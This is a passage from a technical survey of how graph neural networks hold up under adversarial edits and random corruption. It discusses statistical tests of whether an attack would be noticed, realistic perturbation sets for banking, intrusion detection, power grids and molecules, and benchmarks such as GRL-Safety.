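where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the degrees under the fitted law. Λ is large if two separate laws fit much better than one. The usual cut-off, which wrongly rejects 5% of pairs that do share a law, would be 3.84. Zügner and colleagues chose 0.004, which would reject 95% of such pairs, on the grounds that a suspicious person would rather investigate too often than miss an attack.

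The test is less strict than it sounds, because those percentages assume two independent samples, while the altered graph is a copy of the original with a few edges changed. Λ therefore starts at zero, and so few changes barely move it. Gosch and colleagues also point out that not all real networks follow a power law.

### How many nodes must change

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not assume that degrees follow a power law. For every degree d, it compares the share of nodes with at most d edges in the two graphs, and its statistic is the largest difference. In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) applied the test to degrees and clustering coefficients at the 5% level. They ran several attacks on the Cora citation network and recorded the largest alteration that neither test detected. This was 7.5% of the edges for PGD, an attack guided by the model's gradients, and 2.5%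 for adding edges at random. It was only 0.75% for some versions of Structack, the paper's own attack, which concentrates on nodes with few edges.

The low figure for Structack follows from the size of the graph. With n nodes in each graph, D has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n). The paper's version of Cora has 2,485 nodes, so about 96 of them must cross the same degree. If every node that Structack touches has one edge, adding 38 edges (0.75%) moves only 76 nodes from degree 1 to degree 2, while adding 50 edges (1%) moves 100, which is enough to pass the threshold. The same arithmetic fits the published limits for the degree-based versions on the paper's other four networks.

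The test therefore responds to how many nodes change, regardless of which ones they are or how much harm the change does. Three decoy payments around account A could never change 96 nodes. The degree-preserving swap described earlier can even rewire the whole graph while D for degrees stays at zero.

*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) proposed measuring degree assortativity instead, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. Gosch and colleagues show that a slightly more restricted swap preserves assortativity too. They also note that effective attacks changed it by less than 1% on most datasets. Wholesale rewiring would probably noticeably change the clustering coefficients, because it breaks up triangles, so several tests together are harder to pass than one.

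### Fake nodes and homophily

The homophily test comes from research on attacks that add new nodes, such as fake accounts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, measured the homophily of node u by features, since an attacker doesn't know every label:

h_u = cosine similarity of x_u and Σ_j x_j / √(d_j d_u),

where x is a node's feature vector, d its degree, and j runs over u's neighbours. Fake nodes designed purely to cause damage looked so unlike their neighbours that the graph acquired a long tail of low values.

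Such nodes are easy to remove. On Cora, the best defence that exploits dissimilarity between neighbours kept 83.1% accuracy under one attack, compared with 85.7% under no attack. When the attack also had to keep homophily high, accuracy fell to 52.6%. If the defence had been tested only against the more conspicuous attack, it would have seemed nearly perfect. Ignoring whether an attack would be noticed can therefore make a model look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

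The measure works less well when the alteration changes links between existing nodes. Chen and colleagues found that this shifts the homophily distribution only slightly. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* used the measure on graphs of how news spreads, where the added nodes were real users from other graphs. Homophily did not fall significantly with a budget of 5% or 25%, and for most models the larger budget raised it.

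Recent work still relies on such statistics. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), which attacks graphs whose nodes carry text, measures structural stealth by changes in degree and homophily. People could also rate the edited text.

### Alterations chosen to pass the test

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined how the four tests in the table perform when an attacker knows which one the defender uses. They altered between 4% and 20% of Cora's edges with PGD. For each test, they then made an adaptive version of the attack with the same number of changes, chosen from a larger pool to score low on that test. Noticeability scores fell by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The adaptive versions reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points less than the original attack, and the versions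 designed to evade the clustering and likelihood-ratio tests did more damage than the original.

They also measured how large an adaptive alteration must be before each test detects it. Scores stayed near zero until between 5% and 12% of edges had changed, and every test needed more than 10% to reach significance at the 5% level. That is over 500 added edges in a network of 5,278. Hussain and colleagues found lower limits, but their attacks were not designed to pass the tests, so those limits are weak evidence about attacks that are.

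Jo and colleagues conclude that a good measure should be non-bypassable and sensitive. A measure is non-bypassable if an attacker can lower the score only by giving up much of the attack's effect. It is sensitive if the score is substantial even when few edges have changed. A measure can have one property without the other. For example, if an attacker can cut a score from very high to moderately high without weakening the attack, the measure is bypassable but may still be sensitive.

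### Scoring single edges

Their own measure, HideNSeek, starts from a model called LEO that scores how genuine each edge looks. LEO combines a score from an ordinary GNN, a score from a GNN that runs on a graph of inferred relationships, and a score for the similarity of the two nodes' features. It trains only on the altered graph, treating existing edges as genuine and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as false. Because some existing edges are planted, each round of training leaves out the existing edges with the lowest scores.

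HideNSeek then reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen planted edge scores lower than a randomly chosen original one, with ties counting half. In the toy graph, suppose LEO gives 0.9 to A–B, 0.8 to C–D, 0.5 to B–C and 0.6 to the planted edge A–D. The planted edge scores lower than two of the three originals, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. (The formulas in the paper's appendix divide by the number of edges ranked so far, which would not produce an AUROC, but the reported values fit the standard definition.)

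Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other scorers on six networks and five attacks, with 10% of edges altered. LEO performed best in 23 of the 28 combinations they could run. Three of the other five used the PGD attack.

| Network | Share of same-class links | LEO, AUROC under PGD | Best other scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.874 | 0.809 (feature similarity) |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 0.931 | 0.882 (feature similarity) |
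| Cora-ML | 0.79 | 0.930 | 0.881 (matrix factorization) |
| LastFMAsia | 0.87 | 0.853 | 0.896 (homophily) |
| Chameleon | 0.24 | 0.880 | 0.943 (degree) |
| Squirrel | 0.21 | 0.926 | 0.955 (clustering) |

In the last three rows, a simple regression on one of the old statistics beat LEO. Those statistics evidently carry useful information about individual edges, much of which is lost when a test pools them over the whole graph. But no single statistic is reliable. The degree regression that did best on Chameleon had an AUROC of 0.25 on LastFMAsia, where it rated planted edges as more genuine than real ones.

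The same approach works for features. Zügner and colleagues allowed an attack to add a word to a paper only if the word often appears alongside the paper's other words. On Cora, this rule distinguished planted features from real ones with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.77, while a learned feature scorer reached 0.77 to 0.94.

### Whether a learned measure can be bypassed

Attackers can bypass HideNSeek too, though less easily. Jo and colleagues define the bypassable rate as roughly the share of the noticeability score that an attacker can remove while doing the same damage. They describe HideNSeek as 0.38 to 5.75 times less bypassable than the best existing measure, and give the largest gap as 85.19%. These figures are consistent if HideNSeek's rate was 28% to 85% lower than that measure's. At the low end of that range, an attacker could still remove almost three quarters as much of the score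 as with the existing measure.

Even these figures may be optimistic. In the main comparison, the adaptive attack changed only the order in which it added a fixed set of PGD edges, and an attacker free to choose the edges could do at least as well. LEO is also partly made of GNNs and trains on the altered graph, so it may share weaknesses with the models whose safety is in question.

HideNSeek meets the demand for sensitivity largely by construction. AUROC depends on how planted edges rank, not on how many there are, so a single planted edge with the lowest score gives a perfect 1.0. But even an unaltered graph has a lowest-scoring edge. A high AUROC therefore means that LEO tends to score planted edges lower than original ones, not that a defender would know whether a graph contains any planted edges.

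### Harmful edges tend to look unusual

An attacker who avoids unusual-looking edges may also have to avoid the most damaging ones. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* proposes a measure of how strongly an added edge disturbs a prediction:

noise(u, v) = dissimilarity(u, v) / √(n_u n_v),

where n counts a node, its neighbours and the new neighbour, and dissimilarity is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities that a GNN predicts for the two nodes. In the toy graph, the edge A–D has a noise of 0.55. Linking A to C instead would have a noise of 0.29, because C looks less honest than D and has more neighbours. That link would leave A's score at 0.53, still above the threshold.

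Noise measures influence, but the paper doesn't test whether anyone would notice the added edges. It calls its attacks unnoticeable only because the budget equals the target's degree. On Cora, however, the nodes that its two strongest attacks linked to the targets had an average degree below 2, compared with 4.1 for the whole network, and none belonged to the target's class. A similarity-based scorer picks out such links between dissimilar nodes in a homophilous graph.

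The study covers only added edges and homophilous graphs, and the connection probably weakens elsewhere. On Chameleon and Squirrel, where most links join different classes, feature similarity detected randomly added edges with an AUROC of only 0.56 and 0.49, respectively. A test on such graphs could allow harmful edges that look entirely normal.

### Without a clean copy

The four statistical tests compare an altered graph with its original, and HideNSeek requires a list of the planted edges. A bank has neither the original graph nor such a list, and its payment graph changes every minute. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their tests and suggest using models of how graphs grow, or data that record when each edge appeared. A more useful null hypothesis for a bank would be that today's changes resemble those of an ordinary day. With a million accounts, the KS test on degrees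 rejects once about 1,900 of them cross the same degree. Ordinary business would probably cause that within a day, but the test would not detect decoys around a few accounts.

LEO's edge scores can be computed without a clean copy of the graph, so a bank could rank its payments by score and investigate the lowest. The AUROC doesn't measure how much work this would take. A detector with an AUROC of 0.89, about what LEO achieved on Cora for random planted edges, could catch 75% of planted edges while flagging 15% of genuine ones. If an attacker increased the number of edges in Cora by 2%, a defender with those rates would catch 79 of the 106 planted edges but would also have to check 792 genuine ones, about ten for each planted edge caught.

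## Which changes to a graph can happen in real applications

Most conceivable changes to a bank's payment graph can't happen in practice, so the bank doesn't need protection from them. A fraudster can send new payments from his own accounts, but he can't delete a stranger's past payments. A budget that only counts edges treats these two changes as equal. Defining a realistic perturbation set requires knowing who can change what and how difficult each change is. The set also depends on the hazard, since a fraudster mostly adds edges while a data feed that loses records only removes them.

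### A perturbation set for a small bank

In the toy graph, payments link A to B, B to C and C to D. Suppose it also contains two shops, E and F, each with a suspicion score of 0.2, and that payments link D to E and E to F. A criminal controls A and B, and the bank wants to list every graph he could produce in one day. Let V be the accounts, L the existing links, N the new ones and K the accounts he controls. The perturbation set is

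P(G) = { (V, L ∪ N) : N ⊆ T, n_u(N) ≤ b_u for every u in K, Σ_{e∈N} c(e) ≤ C },

where n_u(N) is the number of new links that start at account u.

| Part | Meaning | Value here | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| L ∪ N | Old links stay | All five | The bank keeps its records |
| T | Permitted new links | A or B to C, D, E or F | The criminal can't send money from other accounts |
| b_u | Limit per account | 2 | The bank caps new payees per day |
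| c(e) | Cost of a link | $10 to a shop, $50 to C or D | He must first obtain a private person's account details |
| C | Total cost | $70 | His funds for the day |

B already has a link to C, so T contains seven links. All 16 combinations of the four shop links are within the limits. The criminal can afford only one of the three possible payments to private people. Each of these three can be combined with up to two shop payments in 11 ways, one of which breaks the limit per account. The total is 16 + 3 × 10 = 46 graphs, including the original.

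A plain budget can allow graphs that can't happen and exclude some that can. Six accounts make 15 pairs, so a budget of up to three changes allows 1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576 graphs, of which 531 can't happen that day. It also excludes one graph that can happen, in which the criminal makes all four shop payments for $40.

The costs also affect which attack the bank should expect. Under the averaging model, a payment from A to D costs $50 and lowers A's score from 0.70 to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.5. Payments from A to both shops cost $20 and lower it to 0.45. The first attack is smaller by edge count, but the criminal would prefer the second. A plain budget would even let him delete the old payment between A and B, a single change that would lower B's score from 0.53 to 0.40.

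The set's accuracy depends on how well the bank knows the limits and prices. If somebody leaks the customers' account details and every payment then costs $10, the set grows from 46 graphs to 77, even though the graph and the model stay the same.

Other applications fill in the formula differently.

| Application | Nodes and edges | Accidental faults | What an adversary could afford | What is out of reach |
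|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Accounts; payments | Missing, late or duplicate records | New or redirected payments from his own accounts | Other people's past payments |
| Network intrusion | Endpoints; traffic between them | Lost traffic records | Extra traffic from machines he controls | Erasing recorded traffic |
| Malware | Functions in a program; calls | Calls that the extraction tool misses | Rewriting his own program | Changes that stop the program from working |
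| Power grids | Junctions; lines | Line outages, wrong switch reports | False readings from a few devices | A new line overnight |
| Sensor networks | Sensors; closeness | Silent or drifting sensors | Tampering with a few sensors | Changing the distances between sensors |
| Molecules | Atoms; bonds | Wrongly recorded structures | Submitting a different molecule | A carbon atom with five bonds |

### Launderers who redirect their own payments

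*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) compares a restricted set of perturbations with an unrestricted one on simulated bank data from IBM. The detectors classify each payment as legal or illicit, and they are trained on earlier payments and tested on later ones. Each payment is a separate edge with its own amount and time. If the graph had only one edge per pair of accounts, it couldn't represent redirecting just one of several payments between them. More than half of the account pairs with any payments have several, and those pairs account for over 91% of all payments.

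In the restricted test, launderers can change only the recipient of their own illicit payments, and the new recipient must be another account involved in laundering. The sender, amount and time stay the same, and nobody adds or removes payments. The money still moves between criminal accounts, so the payment's correct label is still "illicit". In the unrestricted test, the attacker can redirect any payment to any account.

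The next table gives the size of both sets for one of the datasets, which has 515,088 accounts and 5.1 million payments. Damage is the relative fall in PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged payments that are illicit) against recall (the share of illicit payments that the model flags).

| | Own illicit payments only | Any payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payments open to change | 1,611 | About 863,000 |
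| Possible new recipients for each | 6,355 | 515,086 |
| Possible single changes | 10 million | 445 billion |
| Largest budget tested | 50%, or about 806 payments | 10%, or about 86,000 payments |
| Damage at that budget, across datasets | Up to a fifth | 39% to 70% |
| Damage from random redirection | Much smaller | 19% to 64% |

Heijmans and colleagues warn against comparing the two percentage budgets directly. A tenth of all payments is over 100 times as many as half of the illicit ones. Redirecting payments at random, which takes no skill, also caused most of the damage in the last column on some datasets. Within the restricted set, damage stayed below 5% when launderers redirected up to 5% of their payments. At 50%, a second detector lost about 3% on one dataset and 24% on another, so the result still depends on the data even when the set of changes is realistic.

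The restricted set favors launderers by treating them all as a single attacker who knows the model's parameters and can use any of over 6,000 accounts. But it doesn't let them split a payment, change its timing or open an account, although splitting payments and changing their timing are documented practices. The figures for this set are therefore not an upper limit on what launderers could do.

The choice of set also affects adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked graphs. When Heijmans and colleagues trained with the restricted set, PR-AUC on unaltered data changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. With the unrestricted set, it fell by 2.0 to 6.5 points, and on two of four datasets the adversarially trained model did worse than the ordinary one until attackers redirected more than 2% of all payments. A bank that trained against impossible attacks could get worse results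 on ordinary payments every day and gain little protection.

### Intruders who can add traffic but not erase it

Network intrusion detectors work on flows, which are records of which endpoints communicated, for how long and how much data they exchanged. Each endpoint is a node and each flow is an edge. Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe how an intruder can change this graph once he controls a machine inside a company. He can add edges, because the traffic he sends is recorded, and he can add nodes by contacting endpoints that weren't in the graph. To remove an edge, he would have to break into the equipment that records traffic or builds the graph, which is typically among the best protected in the network. He could in principle fake traffic from someone else's machine, but common filters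 block it. Anything he adds must also look plausible to a human inspector, and his original intrusion still has to work.

The same action can change a graph in different ways, depending on how engineers build the graph. Some detectors use a node for every combination of network address and port, so contacting a new port on a known machine adds a node. Others use one node per address, so the same contact only adds an edge.

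Restricting attacks to feasible ones made the payment detectors look much safer, but it doesn't have this effect for every detector. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on two public traffic datasets, CTU-13 and TON-IoT. The attacker can't see the training data, the model or its predictions, and can only send traffic from machines already under the attacker's control. On unaltered data, the detector for the Menti botnet caught every malicious flow. When the attacker added ordinary-looking traffic, it caught 2.7% on average across the attack sizes. After further training on graphs with rearranged harmless flows, it caught 92.6%.

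The defence helped the Menti detector more than the others. Larger attacks didn't always do more harm. When the added traffic was itself malicious, detection often recovered as the amount increased, because so much of it formed a recognisable pattern, so testing only the largest attack could miss the most harmful one. New nodes had little effect until there were more than 100 of them.

Equipment faults do the opposite and remove flows from the graph. In *REAL-IoT*, Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025) measured the effects of both kinds of change on a dataset that merges traffic from smart-home devices and two conventional computer networks. The results here are for E-GraphSAGE, the design Galli and colleagues also used.

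| Change to the graph | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 30% of edges removed at random | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 20% new nodes | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

A budget that mixed additions and removals equally would use half its changes on removals, which an intruder can't make and which did no visible harm here. The table also shows that the new nodes caused false alarms rather than missed attacks, since recall hardly changed. For a company, this means analysts waste hours, which is a different problem from an undetected break-in. A detector can also be stable but useless. Anomal-E, another detector in the study, kept an accuracy of 0.81 however many edges were removed, but it caught only about a tenth of the attacks even on the clean graph.

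Malware detectors often use a function call graph, in which the nodes are a program's functions and an edge means that one function calls another. The adversary wrote the program, so he controls almost the whole graph, and a limit of five or even 500 changed edges doesn't reflect any real restriction on him. But the program must still run and do its damage after he changes it, so a perturbation set for malware would require checking the program's behaviour after each change.

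### Power grids and sensor networks

In a power grid, the nodes are buses, the junctions where lines, generators and consumers connect. Storms and equipment failures take lines out of service, but a new line takes years to build, so the perturbation set for the physical network is small. The IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid, has 186 lines and transformers, and there are 17,392 ways to lose at most two of them. Allowing up to two changes among all 6,903 pairs of buses would give about 23.8 million graphs. A computer can run a model on all 17,392 real cases and find the exact worst result among them, without relying on a search for the most harmful change.

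This set is incomplete because the model's input comes from meters and status reports, which can be wrong. If a storm cuts a line, power flows differently and the model should change its forecast. If a faulty switch wrongly reports that the line is out, the old forecast is still right. Both events delete the same edge from the input graph. A test that deletes edges and keeps the old labels covers only the false report, while one that recalculates the power flows covers only the storm. An adversary with access to a few devices could also falsify their reports. But power entering a bus must equal power leaving it, apart from small losses, so false readings that are inconsistent with neighbouring ones can reveal the tampering. A set for false readings would therefore need to limit which devices the adversary can reach and require the readings to satisfy this balance.

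In many sensor networks, the edges aren't physical at all. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that poor benchmarks threaten the relevance of graph learning, criticise this in common datasets of road traffic and air quality. The makers of these datasets computed a weight for each pair of sensors from the distance between them, and kept only the pairs above a threshold. A typical weight is

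w = exp(−d² / s²),

where d is the distance and s sets the scale. With s = 5 km, a threshold of 0.5 links sensors up to 4.2 km apart, while a threshold of 0.1 links them up to 7.6 km apart. If the sensors are spread evenly over a city, the second choice gives each about 3.3 times as many neighbours. A budget of 5% of the edges then also allows 3.3 times as many changes, although the sensors and the hazards are the same.

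Bechler-Speicher and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary and say it may misrepresent how the system behaves, but they experimented on other kinds of graph, so their results don't show how much the threshold affects forecasts. Missing or faulty readings are the more relevant hazard for a safety test. A sensor may stop reporting or drift, and the failure of one communications hub can cut off dozens of neighbouring sensors at once. A realistic test set would keep the edges fixed and remove the readings of single sensors and of whole groups that share equipment. Random failures spread across the city would be much easier for the model to handle, because most sensors that stopped reporting would still have working neighbours.

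### Molecules, where a new edge means a new substance

Most changes to a molecular graph are chemically impossible. A carbon atom normally forms four bonds and a hydrogen atom one, so a budget that lets a tester connect any two atoms will allow many structures that can't exist.

Many of the remaining changes turn the molecule into another substance. Ethanol's carbon and oxygen atoms are bonded in the order C–C–O, with hydrogen atoms filling the remaining places. Removing one edge and adding another gives C–O–C, dimethyl ether. Ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas, so a model that predicted the same boiling point for both would be over-robust. An adversary who wants a favourable toxicity prediction can submit a different molecule, but the prediction then applies to that molecule and not to the original.

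Some changes to a molecule's graph preserve the correct answer. Many drug-like molecules constantly switch between two forms that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom and a double bond. A database may record either form, but the substance is the same, so a model should give the same prediction for both. A set of these alternative forms would be small, and each form would be chemically valid and have the same label as the original.

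Unfamiliar molecules are a more common hazard. Guo and colleagues tested this by dividing molecules into training and test sets in two ways. One split was random, and the other gave the test set only molecules whose scaffolds were absent from training. A scaffold is the core of a molecule, made up of its ring systems and the pieces that connect them. The BACE dataset contains molecules tested against an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, and the Tox21 dataset contains toxicity measurements. The figures are AUROC in percent, where guessing gives 50.

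| Model | BACE, random | BACE, new scaffolds | Tox21, random | Tox21, new scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.5 | 52.1 | 78.5 | 72.5 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.7 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 74.9 |
| BGRL | 85.3 | 61.7 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| OFA | 84.0 | 66.6 | 81.8 | 75.5 |

All ten models in the study did worse on new scaffolds, by 9.7 to 23.6 points on BACE and 5.4 to 7.5 on Tox21. On BACE, GraphSAGE had the smallest drop and BGRL the largest, but BGRL still predicted better than GraphSAGE on new scaffolds. For a chemist screening new molecules, the score on new scaffolds matters more than the drop. The test inputs are real molecules with measured properties, so there is no need to check whether an altered graph is valid or keeps its label.

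Models may not use the bonds at all. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained three GNN designs on three sets of molecules, once with the real bonds and once with a fixed, regular pattern of edges that contained no chemical information. In five of the nine comparisons, models did as well or better with the regular pattern as with the real bonds. This is weak evidence about any one model, because each setting had only three runs and the results varied widely between them. But if a model gets little from the bonds, a tester who alters them and finds its predictions stable can conclude little about whether it has learned chemistry.

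### Records of attacks that failed

Building perturbation sets like these requires records of what goes wrong, but few are public. Heijmans and colleagues' payment data came from a simulator, and CTU-13's creators ran the botnets themselves. Staged attacks have reliable labels, but they can't show how often real attacks occur or what real attackers would try.

Real records tend to omit successful attacks, because an attack is recorded when somebody detects it. *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collected call graphs from 10,057 recent Android apps. It counted an app as malicious if at least two antivirus programs flagged it, and as harmless if none did. This rule is a sensible way to exclude false alarms, but any malware that evaded every antivirus program would count as harmless, and a detector that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong.

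The older collections also contain many duplicates. Hossain and colleagues found that about 40% of the apps in MalNet-Tiny, a common dataset, were duplicates of others, as were 41% in CICMalDroid. If the same graph is in both the training and test sets, a model can classify it correctly by memorizing it. When they removed the duplicates from CICMalDroid, GraphSAGE's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), averaged across classes, fell from 78.4 to 63.9. The best method scored 82.5 on the cleaned dataset but only 18.8 on the new one. Much of that gap may come from the new dataset's 26 classes, some with fewer than ten apps, compared with five classes in CICMalDroid. The best method's accuracy on the new dataset was 77.1%, compared with 59.5% for always answering "harmless".

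Other records are confidential. Banks can't publish their customers' payments, and a map of a grid's weak points would help an attacker. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest generating artificial graphs that resemble the private ones, but they note that this is an unsolved problem and that researchers have used GNNs to re-identify people in anonymised data. Anonymising can also remove information that a safety test needs. MalNet, a large collection of malware graphs, leaves out the names and code of all functions as potentially sensitive, so a tester can't tell whether an edited graph still describes a working program. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) points out that the programs themselves are public anyway, and restores some of the missing information.

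### Labels and networks that change

Even in simulated data, the correct labels after an edit can be unclear. Heijmans and colleagues also tested a detector on artificial graphs in which each account's label depends on the pattern of payments around it, such as whether it belongs to a cycle of five payments. After an attack redirected 10% of the payments, PR-AUC for cycles of five and six fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. But redirecting a payment can break a cycle, which can change an account's correct label. If one payment in ten is redirected at random, a given cycle of five survives with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The share of labels that stay the same may differ from this, because an account can belong to several cycles and redirection can create new ones. The paper's formulas compare predictions with the original labels, so part of the measured drop may come from predictions that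 are correct for the new graph. Recounting the cycles after each attack would show how large that part is.

Another obstacle is that researchers often have only one graph for a whole domain. It may contain a million nodes, but if they all come from one company's network in one month, they share that company's equipment, habits and mistakes. Zhan and colleagues converted several intrusion datasets to a common format to see how much this matters. In its original paper, E-GraphSAGE had reported accuracies of 0.936 and 0.997 on two collections of device traffic. In the common format, it reached 0.983 on device traffic but only 0.640 on traffic from an office network. The conversion may account for part of such differences, because it can remove features that a design relies on. A company that buys a detector faces both problems, since its network and recording equipment differ from those used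 to develop the detector.

Zhan and colleagues worked around the lack of records by building a physical testbed. They connected small computers that imitate household devices, attacked them and recorded the traffic. Every change in the resulting graph is feasible because it happened, and they know which traffic came from their attacks. But a laboratory has few devices and no ordinary users, so the testbed can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen in people's homes.

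### Citation networks, where nobody attacks

Because of these obstacles, many robustness tests use citation networks such as Cora, which are public, small enough for repeated experiments, and familiar enough that new results can be compared with earlier ones. These networks are useful for studying how an added edge changes a prediction, but they provide almost no evidence about risk. Nobody profits when a model assigns a machine-learning paper to the wrong topic, so the hazard has no known frequency and would do almost no harm.

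The usual perturbations add or delete links between any two existing papers, which is also mostly impossible in a real citation graph. A reference list is fixed once the paper is published, so someone who wanted to add links to an old paper would have to publish new papers that cite it. A set of changes that followed the rules of publishing would contain new nodes with plausible reference lists and no deletions. It would be much like the intruder's set and very different from what the standard budget allows.

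Bechler-Speicher and colleagues add that a link can be reasonable without being informative, since a paper's text may indicate its topic better than its citations do. They recommend that every benchmark include a well-tuned model that ignores the edges. This is good advice for safety tests too, because changes to the edges cannot affect such a model. If a GNN is no more accurate, it exposes its users to a hazard without any benefit.

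Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, has since checked several of their complaints on a large scale, using language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on Cornell, a small graph of university web pages, the best published model without edges beats every graph-based result in the paper. This comparison favours the models without edges, because it sets the best of many attempts across the whole literature against the results of a single paper. Even so, testing edge changes on Cornell is hard to justify when the simplest protection is to ignore the edges.

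The same analysis suggests that criticism alone doesn't change which datasets researchers use. Cornell belongs to a group of old heterophilous datasets with known flaws, including test data that leak into training. Among 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five common groups of benchmarks, 42.4% used this group, and Ritzert finds that its use is growing.

The position paper is more optimistic about neighbouring research on three-dimensional molecules and proteins, which it says has flourished partly because of meaningful benchmarks built on real data. Some of the same researchers later helped build *GraphBench* (2025), a collection that covers social networks, chip design, logic, optimisation and earth systems. It splits training and test data in ways that suit each domain and documents how every dataset was generated. The optimisation and logic tasks are promising for safety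 tests because a program can often recompute the right answer after a change. They don't include a fraudster's costs or a sensor's failure rate, which still have to come from banks and network operators. Ritzert's leaderboard excludes results under attack or on shifted data, so a bank can look up which model is most accurate but not which one withstands the changes its customers and criminals can make.

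## Tests with random corruption and changed data

Lost payment records, drifting sensors and unfamiliar molecules are hazards that involve no attacker, so a tester can simulate them instead of searching for the most harmful change. The tester picks an operator, a rule for damaging the input or changing the source of the test data. The tester then applies it at increasing severity and reports how far performance falls below its level on clean data.

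Random edge deletion is a common operator. Suppose each of the three original links in the toy graph (A–B, B–C and C–D) is deleted with probability p, independently of the others. A, C and D keep their correct labels whichever links are deleted. B, which is fraudulent, gets a score of 0.4 and is labelled honest if it loses its link to A but keeps its link to C. The probability of this is p(1 − p).

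| Share of links deleted | B mislabelled | Accuracy over all four accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 16% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 93.8% |
| 80% | 16% | 96.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The largest drop is about six points, and all of it comes from one account. The model recovers once most links are gone, because each account's own score is enough to label it correctly. More damage doesn't always cause more failures, so a test at a single severity can miss the worst level.

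### What GRL-Safety measures

GRL-Safety, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, applies many such operators under the same conditions. It covers 12 models and 25 datasets, though not every test can be run on every model. It groups its tests into five axes: corruption, changed data, class imbalance, fairness and interpretation.

| Test | What the tester does | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature noise | Adds random noise to all features after training | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 times each feature's spread | Drop in accuracy |
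| Edge deletion | Removes links at random after training | 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% | Drop in accuracy |
| Degree shift | Trains on the 60% of nodes with the most links, tests on the 20% with the fewest | One level | Drop in accuracy |
| Temporal shift | Trains on papers up to 2010, tests on papers from 2017 onwards | One level | Drop in accuracy |
| Scaffold shift | Tests on molecules with unfamiliar cores | One level | Drop in AUROC |
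| Unseen entities | Keeps a quarter of a knowledge graph's items out of training | One level | Rank of the correct answer |
| Class imbalance | Cuts the labels of rarer classes to a fraction of the largest class | 1/5, 1/10 or 1/20 | Recall for common and rare classes |
| Head–tail gap | Compares the fifth of nodes with the most links and the fifth with the fewest | None | Difference in accuracy |
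| Attribution fidelity | Hides the edges that an explanation marks as important | 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of nearby edges | Effect compared with hiding random edges |

The benchmark leaves out adaptive attacks and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Its edge operator only deletes links, so it can't represent a decoy payment. The benchmark also applies each operator separately, although a failing data feed might lose links and garble features at the same time.

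The next table shows average accuracy on four networks at the highest severity, with the drop from clean accuracy in brackets. DeepWalk and Node2vec learn only from random walks along the links, so feature noise doesn't apply to them. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GIT, UniGraph2 and OFA are graph foundation models, which train on many graphs before adapting to a new one.

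| Model | Feature noise at scale 2 | Half of links deleted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | – | 50.2 (9.63) |
| Node2vec | – | 49.6 (9.84) |
| GAT | 74.0 (1.29) | 73.7 (1.51) |
| GIT | 64.5 (9.47) | 71.1 (3.00) |
| UniGraph2 | 65.5 (5.23) | 68.9 (1.42) |
| OFA | 57.9 (11.98) | 64.0 (5.89) |

Guo and colleagues repeated each test with five differently initialised models, but applied the same random corruption to all five at each severity. The spread they report therefore reflects differences in training, not in which links were removed.

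### Why losing half the links can do little harm

Deleting half of all links lowered GAT's score by only 1.5 points. One reason is that GAT also uses the text attached to each node. Another is that random deletion reduces the evidence from neighbours without biasing it. Suppose a node has four links to its own class and one to another class. If each link disappears with probability 50%, the misleading link is the only one left in one case out of 32. An attacker could produce that case every time by deleting the other four.

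The damage can also rise suddenly. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (Goel, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GNNs find communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves. The tests used artificial networks of 1,000 nodes, each with about 25 links, and deleted up to 70% of the links. A GCN's results stayed fairly stable until 30–50% of the links were gone and then fell sharply, so a test that stopped at 20% would have missed the drop.

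When the deletions instead concentrated on nodes that lie on many shortest paths, the similarity between the GCN's groups and the true ones fell from 0.88 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. At the highest deletion level, GAT's score fell by 76–83% with random deletion and by 81–85% with targeted deletion, so the choice of edges hardly mattered. These losses are much larger than those in GRL-Safety, probably because links largely define a community, whereas a paper's text often indicates its topic without any citations.

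Goel and colleagues discarded any network that split into separate pieces and generated a new one. This keeps the task well defined, but a real outage can cut nodes off completely, and a model may be most likely to fail on those nodes.

### Noise on text embeddings

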